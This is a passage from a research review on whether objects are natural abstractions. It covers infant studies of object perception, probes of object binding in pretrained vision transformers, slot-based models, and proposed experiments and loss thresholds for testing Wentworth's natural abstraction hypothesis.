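| 3 months | 50.7 | 43.8 | 57.8 | 41.3 |
| 5 months | 52.7 | 58.7 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| 9 months | 58.4 | 49.3 | 52.7 | 53.6 |

Three-month-old infants looked longer than the baseline group when a display split apart, and they reacted at least as strongly to two-color displays as to one-color ones. They apparently treated touching surfaces as one object, whatever their color. In earlier experiments, infants of three and five months also treated two touching objects as a single unit until the objects moved separately. Young infants who group surfaces this way are often wrong, because two blocks that touch are usually not joined.

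The results for older infants are harder to interpret. When Spelke and colleagues pooled the two older age groups, infants reacted more to the breakup of one-color displays than of two-color ones, but the difference was not reliable at either age alone. The infants also did not look longer than the baseline group overall. Color and shape changed at the same place, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

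Spelke and colleagues suggest that color and shape come to matter as children learn to recognize particular kinds of object, many of which have a uniform material and a simple outline. If so, color is a learned shortcut for people, as it can be for a network trained on CLEVR. Unlike such a network, infants can already group by motion before they rely on color.

### Counting a duck and a ball

In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) asked whether 10-month-olds use an object's path or its features to identify it as the same object over time.

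In the test of paths, a toy came out from behind a screen on the left and went back, and then an identical toy did the same from behind a second screen on the right. Nothing crossed the gap between the screens, so there had to be two toys. When the screens were gone, 12 infants looked for an average of 9.3 seconds at one toy and 7.5 seconds at two. They had shown no such preference for a single object in introductory trials.

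The test of features used a single wide screen. A yellow duck came out on one side and a white ball on the other, again alternating. Adults conclude that there are at least two toys. The 16 infants looked at one toy for 7.3 seconds and at two for 10.3 seconds, and 15 of them looked longer at two. A group that had seen no toys emerge showed the same pattern (8.3 and 11.7 seconds), so evidently seeing a duck and then a ball didn't make the infants expect two objects. Infants who had first seen both toys side by side passed the test, and by 12 months infants passed without this help.

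A follow-up, *Infants' Ability to Use Object Kind Information for Object Individuation*, replaced the screen with a duck sitting on a toy car. Ten-month-olds didn't use the difference between a duck and a car to divide the pair into two objects, but they did divide it after seeing the duck move independently of the car. Twelve-month-olds divided the pair without seeing the motion. The same preference for movement over appearance thus holds for objects in full view.

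Later work disputes how limited 10-month-olds are. Lin and colleagues (2024) describe experiments in which infants notice when a large ball goes behind a narrow screen and a small one comes out. These infants clearly register size, even though older infants can fail to use it to count objects. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, suggest that the duck and the ball are difficult because infants have to compare two separate events, the toys emerging and the final display, which may be harder than following a single event. On this reading, the failure is partly due to memory or reasoning, and is weaker evidence about what infants take an object to be.

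### What a long look means

All these findings depend on interpreting a long look, which can reflect surprise, novelty or preference. Xu and Carey faced this problem when another 12 infants watched a single toy travel back and forth behind both screens, visible each time it crossed the gap. These infants later looked longer at two toys than at one. They may have expected one toy, but they may also have found two toys more interesting after seeing one over and over.

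Baseline groups help control for preference, but not always for novelty. The choice of measure can also change the result. Before Kellman and Spelke, another researcher trained one-month-olds to suck when they saw a partly hidden triangle, and reported that they perceived it as complete. When Kellman and Spelke measured looking instead, four-month-olds showed no sign of perceiving the triangle as complete. Many infants also drop out. In the experiment with the still rod, 48 finished and 22 did not, mostly because they became fussy.

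The evidence is stronger where different measures agree. Three- and five-month-olds who saw touching objects move separately treated them as two, both in where they looked and in how they reached. *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy* tested the duck-and-ball question by letting infants search with their hands, and also found that they succeed in using features at about 12 months. The claim that motion separates objects early is therefore fairly secure, but the claim that color and shape play no part is much less secure because it rests on failures to find an effect.

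### Shapes that belong together without an edge

Spelke's principles might be a special case of a more general principle. Lengyel, Žalalytė and colleagues (2019), in *Unimodal Statistical Learning Produces Multimodal Object-Like Representations*, propose that people treat anything with consistent statistical properties as an object, and that visible boundaries are just one example of such properties.

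The first experiment used 12 abstract black shapes. Each object was a pair of shapes that always appeared next to each other in the same arrangement. Twenty adults watched 444 scenes for 0.7 seconds each. Every scene contained three pairs packed together, with equal gaps between all neighboring shapes, so no single scene showed where one pair ended.

Each pair appeared in exactly half of the scenes, so the presence or absence of any shape carries 1 bit of information, and its partner carries the same bit. Shapes from different pairs share less than 0.06 bits, as calculated from the published design. Whether a pair is present is an exact natural latent over its two shapes.

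Participants then took two tests. In one, they said which of two pairs looked more familiar, and chose the real pair 77 percent of the time. In the other, they held the handles of a pair of robot arms and pulled on a square made of two pairs, using the smallest force they thought would split it. Separating the two pairs from each other should take 7.5 newtons, while breaking both pairs in half should take 22.5. Virtual clamps held the square together, so participants never found out whether they were right. The force they used had an average correlation of 0.27 with the correct force, although they had only seen the shapes before.

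A second experiment, with 20 other adults, tested the reverse direction. Participants pulled scenes apart, and only the force required distinguished real pairs from false pairs that appeared just as often. The force participants used correlated with the correct force at 0.28, and they later judged the real pairs more familiar 60 percent of the time. This setup closely resembles a scene in which coupling is aligned and appearance is uninformative. The results show that people can learn hidden joints by pulling.

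Lengyel and colleagues acknowledge that the average transfer was weak in both directions. Better evidence is that participants who did well on one test tended to do well on the other. Among 23 people questioned afterwards, the correlation between the tests was 0.84. It was still 0.69 after controlling for how many pairs each person could consciously identify, so deliberate reasoning doesn't seem to explain all of the correlation.

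Lengyel and colleagues conclude that criteria such as cohesion may be sufficient for an object but not necessary, but their experiments support a narrower claim. Before the pulling test, every participant had practiced on colored rectangles and learned that breaking one takes more force than separating two. They also had a lifetime of experience with solid things. They learned from the statistics which shapes formed a unit, not that units hold together. The paired shapes were also always next to each other, so the experiments don't show that people would learn an object made of scattered parts.

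Lengyel, Nagy and Fiser (2021), in *Statistically Defined Visual Chunks Engage Object-Based Attention*, also report that learned groups of shapes affect visual search in the same way as objects with visible boundaries. This supports a statistical theory of objects, but it makes what people treat as an object a less definite target. If consistent co-occurrence is enough, a stripe that always has one color across two blocks might also count as an object.

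### A coarse body for predicting motion

The object boundaries people represent may also differ from a renderer's masks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Approximate Representation of Objects Underlies Physical Reasoning*, propose that people represent an object both as a detailed "shape" for recognition and as a coarse "body" for tracking and predicting collisions. Video games similarly draw a detailed surface but use a simpler outline to calculate impacts.

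Because a coarse outline would fill in some of an object's hollows, Li, Wang and colleagues compared collisions on the hollow side of irregular shapes with collisions on the bulging side.

- *Causality.* One shape moved toward another and stopped, and the other then moved off. Viewers rated how far the first had caused the second to move. Ratings fell as the gap between the shapes grew, but about half as quickly on the hollow side, as if part of the hollow were solid. The analysis included 147 people.
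- *Timing.* The target faded from view, and 178 people pressed a key when they thought the moving shape would reach it. On average they responded 34 milliseconds late for bulges and 2 milliseconds late for hollows, so they expected to hit a hollow slightly sooner.
- *Change.* A shape passed behind a screen and sometimes came out with an added piece. The preprint of the same study reports that 56 people noticed pieces in a hollow that the coarse body would fill about 19 percentage points less often than pieces on a bulge.

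The outline that best explained the causality ratings differed from the true shape by 21.9 percent of the true shape's area, but was more detailed than the smallest convex outline. If this outline covers the whole shape, its intersection over union with the true mask is $1/1.219$, or about 0.82. A model that predicted collisions exactly as people do could therefore score 0.82 instead of 1 on this measure because it represents object shapes as people do.

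The coarse outline may not be specific to physical reasoning. The researchers found the same overall pattern when they repeated the change test with still pictures, which required no motion tracking. The amount of filling that best fit the results also differed between tasks, and was about 8 to 12 percent for timing. People may adjust the detail to the task, or they may simply remember hollows badly.

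The proposal offers another explanation for the duck and the ball. Infants may track coarse bodies, which could be nearly the same for two toys of similar size. A related distinction may exist in other primates. Li, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the monkey dorsal stream, a visual pathway that guides action, encodes the form, orientation and size of objects. This doesn't show that monkeys and people divide a scene at the same places.

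### Principles in the mind or in its machinery

An infant who expects objects to stay in one piece might represent that rule in a form that other mental processes can use. Alternatively, the infant's visual system might follow the rule without representing it. A convolutional network, for instance, tends to group neighboring pixels, though no part of it represents a rule about neighbors.

Kellman and Spelke lean toward representation, suggesting that perceiving objects may depend on an inherent conception of what an object is. Eight-month-olds looked longer when a single object moved behind a screen and removing the screen revealed two. Cohesion therefore seems to guide expectations about hidden objects as well as visible ones, which looks more like knowledge than like a way of processing images.

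The opposing view is that object perception is fast and largely unaffected by what people know. Kellman and Spelke describe adults who repeatedly saw the middle of an irregular figure covered and uncovered. The figure still looked like a simple triangle when covered, even though they knew its real shape. If beliefs shaped perception, this knowledge should have changed what they saw.

Looking times can't easily distinguish between the two views, because both predict the same surprise when an object breaks apart. On either view, the principles accurately describe what the system does. So the finding that infants follow cohesion doesn't show that anything inside them corresponds to it, and the same caution applies to networks.

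### If the principles are innate

Carey and Spelke, in *Science and Core Knowledge*, argue that infants are endowed with several distinct core systems of knowledge. If these include principles about objects, then the fact that all people recognize cups as objects is little evidence about whether objects can be learned from the environment, because people who share inborn principles are closer to one learner than to billions of independent ones. A network without those principles might divide the world differently, even with the same experience.

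Innate principles would still be compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis. Evolution also fits organisms to their environment, and it may have favored the principles of cohesion and contact because solid objects follow them. The convergence would then have happened over generations instead of within one lifetime. But a fixed bias could also have survived because it helped with grasping food or avoiding predators, so its existence doesn't prove that objects are the best summary for every learner.

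The evidence for innateness is weaker than the early experiments might suggest. Four-month-olds have already spent months watching things move. When Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996) showed newborns a moving rod behind a block, they seemed to perceive two separate pieces. The ability to see the rod's visible ends as connected therefore appears to develop after birth. Infants may learn that things that move together are connected, or their vision may have to mature before an inborn principle can operate.

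The most direct way to separate learning from maturation is to control everything a newborn animal sees. Chicks are convenient because they can see and walk soon after hatching. One group could grow up where color and motion mark the same objects, and another where color marks the objects and every small patch moves at random. Both groups would then see scenes where color and motion mark different objects. If both grouped by motion, the preference would be unlikely to come from experience. If the second group followed color, the preference would depend on what the animals had seen. People who gain sight after years of blindness offer another comparison because they have handled objects all their lives without seeing them. If they could segment moving scenes at once but not still ones, learning from touch could explain it, but learning from visual motion could not.

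## Object information inside large pretrained vision models

Researchers have to infer how infants and chicks group things from where the infants look or what the chicks follow. They can examine a neural network more directly, because they can read every number inside it. Large pretrained vision models are interesting for the natural abstraction hypothesis because most have no slots or other built-in parts for objects. If models that learned in different ways all encode which parts of an image belong together, that is some evidence that many learners come to summarize scenes in terms of objects.

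### What a probe measures

Most of these models are vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of square patches and represent each patch by a vector called an embedding. A stack of layers then updates the embeddings, and each layer uses a mechanism called attention to combine information across patches.

A probe is a small classifier trained to answer a question about an image from the transformer's embeddings, while the transformer stays fixed. If a simple probe does well on new images, the embeddings must already contain the answer in an accessible form.

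Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to judge whether two patches belong to the same object, a property they call IsSameObject. Their simplest probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores, which can't work well. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for patches of object A and −1 for patches of object B. The sum is 2 for two patches of A, −2 for two patches of B, and 0 for one of each. Because 0 lies between 2 and −2, no single cutoff can separate the mixed pair from both matching pairs. Multiplying the two numbers works better, since the product is 1 for either matching pair and −1 for the mixed pair.

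The quadratic probe uses products of this kind:

$$P(\text{same}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two embeddings, $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix, $b$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

On ADE20K, a collection of photographs with hand-labeled objects, this probe classified 90.2 percent of pairs correctly using embeddings from DINOv2-Large. Most pairs come from different objects, so always answering "different" would score 72.6 percent. A single cutoff on the distance between two embeddings scored 77.2 percent. The quadratic probe also beat probes that first sorted each patch into an object or a class and then compared the results.

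The probe was trained on human masks, so people still decide what counts as an object, whereas SpelkeNet found movable objects without training on masks. A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Li and colleagues tested whether DINOv2-Large uses its object information by taking the part of each layer-18 embedding that the probe uses and shuffling it among the patches of an image.

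| | No shuffling | Half the patches | All patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling pixels by class (mIoU, %) | 44.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Separating individual objects (mIoU, %) | 35.1 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| DINO training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

Shuffling this part of the embedding made the network worse at its own training task, which suggests that the network relies on something in it. But shuffling any large part might do similar damage, so a stronger test would also shuffle an unrelated part of the same size. A second test replaced this part with its average over the patch's true object. The score for separating individual objects rose to 37.0 percent, while the score for labeling by class fell slightly, to 43.6 percent. This fits the idea that the part holds more information about individual objects than about classes, although the replacement also gave the network information from the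 true masks.

They also made a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat, so that color gave little help. Early layers grouped similar surfaces, middle layers separated the individual cars, and late layers increasingly merged all the cars. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can tell identical patches apart only by their position, so any transformer that separates identical objects must depend on position to some extent.

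### Four ways of training the same kind of network

The next table compares large vision transformers trained on different tasks. The last column gives the share of the "always different" rule's errors that the probe removes.

| Model | Training task | Accuracy (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for different crops of one photograph | 90.2 | 64 |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2 | 42 |
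| CLIP | Match photographs to captions | 82.9 | 38 |
| MAE | Fill in missing patches | 76.3 | 14 |

The masked autoencoder (MAE) scored only 3.7 points above the baseline, so neither the architecture nor training on photographs is enough to produce a strong signal. This result counts against a strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which any network that models photographs well represents their objects in an accessible way. It also fits the earlier finding that learning to reconstruct pixels can favor color over objects.

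The agreement among the other three models is less impressive than it looks, because the supervised model learned from labels that name objects and CLIP learned from captions that often do. Only DINOv2 and MAE learned without human words, and their results differ the most. DINOv2's task also favors objects, though less obviously. Two crops of a photograph often show parts of the same object, so the network benefits from features that stay constant across that object.

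MAE might also store the information in a form that this probe can't decode. The theorem about natural latents guarantees shared information but not a shared format, so a poor result from one probe doesn't contradict it.

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question by placing two dots on each of 255 photographs, in four arrangements, and asking 72 students whether the dots were on the same object. The average distance between the dots was the same for both answers, so distance alone did not help. The students were right 90 percent of the time. For each model, the researchers trained a small two-layer network on about 30,000 other examples to make the same judgment from the model's embeddings at the two dots.

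| Model | Large training set? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Yes | 91.9 |
| DINOv2 | Yes | 89.0 |
| MAE | No | 80.7 |
| DINO | No | 76.5 |
| Supervised | Yes | 72.2 |
| Supervised | No | 70.6 |

Here MAE beat the supervised models. One possible reason is that Adeli and colleagues used only the last layer, while Li and colleagues reported each model's best layer. In Li and colleagues' supervised model, the best layer was about 40 percent of the way through the network, and the last layer may distinguish classes better than individual objects. The two-layer network is also more flexible than a quadratic probe.

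The amount of training data also matters. The original DINO was trained on a smaller dataset than its successors and scored below MAE, so the lead of DINOv2 and DINOv3 may come as much from their larger datasets as from their training task.

A third study, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), found yet another ranking of training tasks. It used linear probes on 25 models to separate the main object of a photograph from its background. Networks that learned by filling in missing patches, including MAE, tended to do best overall, and those that learned to recognize objects tended to do worst. The ranking evidently depends on what the probe has to find, so it is risky to conclude from a single probe that a network lacks information about objects.

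### A signal that fades with distance

In photographs, patches that share an object tend to be near each other, so a probe that goes mostly by nearness can still get a high score. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, argues that the IsSameObject signal is largely local. In this account, the probability that a probe assigns two patches of one object to the same object falls with their distance $d$, measured in patches:

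$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly the signal fades, $c$ is the level at which it stops falling, and $a$ is the size of the part that fades. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, the best fit had $\lambda \approx 5.5$ and $c \approx 0.43$. Singal doesn't report $a$, but the probability was 0.69 for the nearest pairs. If those pairs are about two patches apart, $a$ is about 0.37, and two patches ten apart get

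$$0.37\,e^{-10/5.5} + 0.43 \approx 0.49.$$

The signal also faded with two other types of probe and with CLIP, whose $\lambda$ was about 7.6. MAE's signal was near chance, so there was no fading to measure.

The probe's accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5 percent for objects of two to four patches to 61.6 percent for objects of 64 patches or more. Distance seems to explain most of this drop, because large objects contain more distant pairs, and at a given distance the probability was nearly the same for objects of different sizes.

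A second weakness is that the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than two objects of different classes. Matching the pairs for distance or size left the gap almost unchanged. On COCO the gap was 10.5 points, and it rose to 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches.

Singal compared the trained probe with plain feature similarity, a rule that assigns two patches to the same object when their embeddings point in similar enough directions. This rule had a gap of only 4.8 points for DINOv2 and 6.0 for DINOv3. As Singal concludes, the probe must use something besides overall similarity. But what it adds makes the confusion between individuals worse, so this comparison is stronger evidence of a signal about class than of one about individual objects.

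Two other results fit better with the idea that the networks represent objects. The probe grouped a part with its whole, such as a handle with its mug, as often as it grouped two patches of the whole. It also did no worse on partly hidden objects than on others once Singal matched them for size.

This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it needs replication. The study of depth covers only four layers in each of two models, and the comparison with CLIP and MAE uses one layer and one probe per model. The decay looks fairly well supported, since it appeared in two collections of photographs and with three types of probe, but its size is much less certain. For DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, depending on the probe.

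### Photographs can't settle the dispute

Fading with distance doesn't show that a network lacks a representation of whole objects. Suppose the embeddings contain imperfect evidence about identity, which favors "same object" by 2 to 1 for both a nearby pair of patches and a distant pair. Suppose also that, in the photographs used to train the probe, nearby pairs are three times as likely to come from one object as from two, and distant pairs are three times as likely to come from two. A good probe would combine both sources, giving odds of 6 to 1 for the nearby pair (a probability of 0.86) and 2 to 3 for the distant pair (0.40). The embeddings' evidence is equally strong in both cases, so the decay comes entirely from how often pairs in the photographs share an object. Singal lists the statistics of object masks among the possible causes and doesn't claim to know which is right.

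Class and texture cause the same problem, because two patches of a photograph that both look like dog usually belong to one dog, and two patches of the same fabric usually belong to one sofa. A probe trained on photographs can therefore score well by using these cues, even if the embeddings also contain something closer to object identity. Matching pairs for distance or size, as Singal did, removes one such cue at a time but leaves the others.

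*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) found that DINOv2 stays strongly sensitive to low-level features, such as color and texture, until its late layers, more so than a supervised vision transformer and a convolutional network. Its high score on IsSameObject could therefore come partly from recognizing continuous material.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* comes closest to testing this with altered appearance. Its probes were trained on ordinary photographs and tested on images that kept the same masks but filled the main object and the background with random textures or colors. In some images, a straight line also divided the object into two differently filled parts. Probes on several models did as well as on the original photographs, but probes on most of the object-recognition models did substantially worse. The probes also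 tended to pick out regions that were convex or surrounded by background, even when these were random shapes. Many of these models clearly encode more than familiar textures. But the new textures still changed at the object's outline, and the test never required a model to separate one object from another.

Rendered scenes could do this with a few long bars and the following pairs of patches. The distances in the last two rows are equal.

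| Pair of patches | True answer | Rule based on nearness | Rule based on material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite ends of one brick bar | Same | Different | Same |
| Facing points on two brick bars lying side by side | Different | Same | Same |
| Brick end and fabric end of one bar | Same | No preference | Different |
| Brick ends of two separate bars | Different | No preference | Same |

Neither rule gets all four rows right. Replacing the bars with two identical mugs, or with a mug and a teapot of the same material, would test class in the same way.

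The probe's training scenes should be designed as carefully as the test scenes. At every distance, half of the pairs should come from the same object, whether or not their materials match, so that neither distance nor material predicts the answer. CLEVRTEX can't provide such scenes because each object has one material. CAMO makes material uninformative, but its objects are compact, so distance still helps predict the answer. The designer should also run the probe on an untrained network to check that the probe isn't solving the task by itself.

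### Slots and new combinations of properties

The models discussed so far represent an image as a grid of patches. Slot-based models reduce it to a few vectors, called slots, which recent versions build from pretrained features. If slots correspond to objects, they might help a model handle new combinations of familiar properties.

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this with rendered scenes in the style of CLEVRTEX. Eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials give 192 possible objects. They kept 20 percent of these for testing and trained on 80, 40 or 20 percent. A small or a larger transformer learned to answer questions about the scenes from either DINOv2's 256 patches or the seven slots of DINOSAURv2, a slot model built on the same features. The table gives the percentage of correct answers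 about scenes of unseen objects.

| Input | Small, 80% | Small, 40% | Small, 20% | Larger, 80% | Larger, 40% | Larger, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 42.1 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| DINOv2 patches | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| True properties | 94.6 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

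Slots raised the small transformer's score by up to 12.4 points. The larger transformer did better with patches after the most varied training, and about equally well with either input after the least varied. This suggests that the patches contain most of the same information, but that slots make it easier to use. When Kapl and colleagues replaced the slots with seven-cluster k-means summaries of the same features, the small transformer scored only 53.0 percent after the most varied training, so the benefit doesn't come just from having fewer vectors.

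The last row shows that even with a list of every object's true properties, the larger transformer reached only 76.2 percent after the least varied training. Part of the failure on new combinations therefore comes from the network that answers the questions rather than from how the image is represented.

In a separate test with scanned household objects, unseen backgrounds made almost no difference. After the most varied training, the larger transformer scored 60.1 percent with patches and 59.3 percent with slots on unseen backgrounds, compared with 60.0 and 59.2 percent on familiar ones.

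Results on photographs are less favorable to slots. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, connected each vision model to a language model and asked questions about images. With Qwen2-7B as the language model, DINOv2 scored 58.4 percent on OOD-CV, which has unusual textures and backgrounds, and the best slot model, their own mFRESA, scored 57.3 percent. But Qwen2-7B scored 51.0 percent with random noise in place of the image, so this test leaves little room for vision models to differ.

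SugarCrepe, which leaves more room for improvement, tests whether a model can pick the correct caption of a photograph over an alternative that has, for example, swapped the properties of two objects. DINOv2 scored 88.1 percent and mFRESA 83.2, compared with 53.3 for random noise. Seven slots may leave out too much of a busy photograph, which could outweigh any advantage they might have from keeping each object's properties together.

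Better masks didn't reliably improve scores on this test either. FT-DINOSAUR had a higher mIoU than DINOSAURv2 on COCO (34.5 against 27.3 percent). On SugarCrepe, it scored lower than DINOSAURv2 with the language model Phi-2 (70.9 against 76.0) but higher with Qwen2-7B (81.2 against 78.2). Singh and colleagues conclude that segmentation scores predict usefulness poorly, though in this comparison the model with better masks scored higher or lower depending on the language model used.

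### Planning when the colors change

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested slots in world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action so that a planner can choose what to do. In the main task, a blue disc has to push a gray T-shaped block into a target position. The slot-based model succeeded 84.7 percent of the time in familiar scenes.

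They then changed one thing at a time, without training the models further. When the objects had new colors, the slot model kept the highest success rate. DINO-WM, which predicts DINOv2 patches, got only moderately worse, and LeWM, which learned its visual features from the task's own videos, failed badly. A new background color was hard for all three. In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their usual performance under every change. When the background color or camera angle changed, LeWM fell close to 48 percent, the success rate of random actions.

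Pretrained features seem to explain most of this robustness, as Nazirjonov and colleagues also suggest. The slot model's small lead over DINO-WM is hard to attribute to slots, because the slot model used features from the newer DINOv3.

All three models failed when the pushed block or the disc had a new shape. A new shape changes where the two touch and how the block turns, so what the models learned about pushing apparently didn't extend beyond the shapes they had trained on. The color changes were mild, since a red T is still a single patch of color. A T with a red bar and a blue stem would better test whether the models represent it as one object, because a planner that treated the two parts as separate would predict that pushing the stem leaves the bar behind.

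## Which findings would count for or against natural object abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis involves three claims, and a result can support one without supporting the others. The hypothesis requires more than finding that a model treats a red-and-blue block as one object.

- *Recovery.* A learner can find the objects in a scene.
- *Agreement.* Different learners find the same objects.
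- *Cause.* They agree because of how the world is structured, and not because their designers built them alike.

Wentworth proposes testing whether many kinds of learner use the same abstractions by training predictors or agents in a simulated world whose abstractions are known, then looking for those abstractions inside the trained systems. Rendered scenes suit this experiment, but they can't show that the real world has short summaries, because the designer made sure that the simulated one does. A reviewer of Wentworth's post complained that it doesn't make clear what would count as success or failure.

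### An experiment for each claim

One learner and one scene in which the cues disagree are enough to show recovery. In the square of 64 cubes, for example, the top four rows are red and the bottom four are blue, while the left half slides up and the right half slides down. If a learner trained without masks reports a left object and a right object, it has recovered the objects.

To test whether learners agree, we have to score them against each other as well as against the masks. If two learners both group the cubes by color, the adjusted Rand index between their answers is 1, but each scores about −0.02 against the true objects, which is no better than chance.

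Much of the published evidence on agreement compares how networks represent their inputs, not how they divide a scene. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a few studies in which more powerful models seemed to have more similar representations than weaker ones. One paper from 2021 called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which successful models are all alike. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes a team that asked what such similarity scores mean and found a more complex picture. Even a perfect similarity score for whole images would not settle the question about objects, because two networks can both represent pictures of cups as similar to pictures of mugs and still place the cup's edges differently.

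The hardest claim to test is that the world, rather than the learner's design, causes the learner's groupings, because the two must be varied separately. An experimenter could first keep the learner's design fixed and build three worlds from the same 64 cubes, with random colors in each. Hidden rods join the cubes into two objects, which are the left and right halves in one world, the top and bottom halves in another, and the two sets of alternating squares in a chessboard pattern in the third. A fresh copy of the learner trains in each world. The world determines the groupings if they match the rods every time, and the learner's design determines them if they are always compact halves.

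The designer then keeps the world fixed and changes the learner. Ten convolutional networks with different random seeds add little variety, since they all have a built-in bias toward neighboring pixels. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors, and would learn just as well if someone scrambled every image in the same way. If it finds the same objects as a convolutional network, a shared bias toward neighboring pixels can't be the reason. The fully connected network would probably need far more training data, however.

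*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post, takes a position between natural abstractions and pure coincidence. It argues that learners often reach the same abstraction when they face similar pressures in similar environments, but that a change in architecture or training can lead them to different ones. Its analogy is convergent evolution, which gave sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins similar bodies although their ancestors were very different. Both this view and the natural abstraction hypothesis predict that today's vision models will resemble one another, so only results from learners with very different designs can distinguish the two views.

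### Outcomes and how to read them

The learners in the following table train without masks and are tested on scenes where color conflicts with the objects, unless the row gives another setting.

| Outcome | Reading | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Varied architectures without slots find the objects | Good evidence for recovery and agreement, and some evidence for cause | All the learners favor compact regions |
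| Only models with slots find the objects | Evidence for recovery, but the slots may supply the division | Other models contain the objects in a form that the probe can't read |
| Learners agree on another partition that predicts equally well | Evidence for agreement, but strong evidence against a special status for objects | All the learners favor color |
| Learners predict equally well but choose different partitions | Evidence against agreement | The scenes contain several natural latents, and each learner has room for only one |
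| Learners find scattered dots that move together | Evidence for cause, because compactness can't explain the result | The designers built in grouping by motion |
| Learners find the objects only while color is aligned | Almost no evidence for natural objects, because a color shortcut explains the success | The test images look too unfamiliar |
| Watching and pushing lead to different answers | The division depends on what a learner can observe and do | The videos lack information that the pushes provide |

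Success that depends on slots is hard to interpret. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that slots just limit memory, as any efficient learner's memory must be limited. Designers can test this by giving a model one short vector for the whole scene instead of slots. If the model still organizes the vector by object, the memory limit is probably what matters. If objects appear only when the vector is split into separate pieces, the designers have supplied an important part of the object structure themselves.

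A learner that finds objects only when color aligns with object boundaries has made no mistake by the theory's standard, but its success gives no reason to think it would still find them if they were colored differently.

The comparison in the last row is fair only if both learners have the same evidence. A learner that pushes things has evidence that a learner that only watches lacks, so the theorem doesn't require them to agree. The designer can equalize the evidence by recording every push and its result, then giving the watching learner the recordings and the place and direction of each push. Any remaining disagreement must come from how the learners use the evidence. If all the pushing learners agreed with each other and the watching learners did not, objects might be natural only for learners that act on the world, which is a narrower claim than Wentworth's.

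### When a failure counts

A network that predicts a scene badly doesn't meet the natural latent theorem's condition of equal predictions, so how it groups the pixels doesn't test the theorem. The video models that could barely reproduce their textured sprites don't meet this condition, and their failures show little more than that they learned that world poorly.

A learner that predicts well but groups things differently would be stronger counterevidence. For example, a network might correctly predict where every cube will slide and what every push will do, even though nothing inside it corresponds to the two objects. This result would not contradict the theorem, but it would count against the further expectation that learners use natural latents internally. Without that expectation, the theorem has little bearing on real networks.

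This condition could protect the hypothesis from refutation unless researchers decide beforehand how well a learner has to predict and how large it may be. Otherwise, if a learner fails to find objects, a defender can blame its predictions after seeing the results. If the predictions are excellent, the defender can say instead that the learner might not need abstractions because it has enough memory and computing power to track every cube separately.

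### A loss threshold set in advance

The threshold below is a proposal, worked out for the 64 cubes. Suppose each cube has one of eight colors and moves in one of eight directions, so its color and its direction carry 3 bits each. Color is uniform within each of the top and bottom halves, and direction is uniform within each of the left and right halves.

Describing every cube separately takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits. Grouping by object takes 198 bits, 6 for the two directions and 192 for the individual colors. Grouping by color also takes 198 bits, 6 for the two colors and 192 for the individual directions. The number of bits needed to specify the groups is the same either way and is left out of these totals. So if a learner can store only one grouping, both choices predict equally well.

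Let $L$ be a learner's average loss on new scenes, measured as the number of bits it needs to encode a scene using its predictions. Its score is

$$g = \frac{L_{\text{separate}} - L}{L_{\text{separate}} - L_{\text{objects}}} = \frac{384 - L}{384 - 198}.$$

The score $g$ is 0 for a learner that treats every cube separately and 1 for one that makes full use of the objects. A threshold of $g \ge 0.98$ allows a loss of up to about 201.7 bits. The learner that groups by color passes, so its failure to find the objects counts as evidence against natural object abstractions. A learner that splits each object in two has to describe four directions instead of two, which raises its loss to 204 bits. Its score of about 0.97 narrowly misses the threshold, so its failure to find the objects doesn't count.

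The color-grouping learner must be able to reach the threshold. If only learners that had found the objects could reach it, no failure could count against the hypothesis. The designer therefore has to include worlds where another grouping predicts as well as the objects do. A learner with room for both groupings could reduce its loss to 12 bits, and we would then expect to find both the objects and the color regions inside it.

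The experimenters also need to limit how many learners' failures they excuse. For example, they could give each of ten kinds of learner a million scenes and fixed memory and compute, and announce that the hypothesis loses support if fewer than five reach the threshold. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be useful to systems with limited bandwidth. If most such systems can't learn to predict a simple world of solid objects, the latents may exist but be of little use to them.

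The theorem can't justify choosing 98 percent over 95 or 99.9. It allows the conditions on the latents to hold approximately, but it assumes that the two agents' predictions match exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that relaxing this assumption can cause serious problems.

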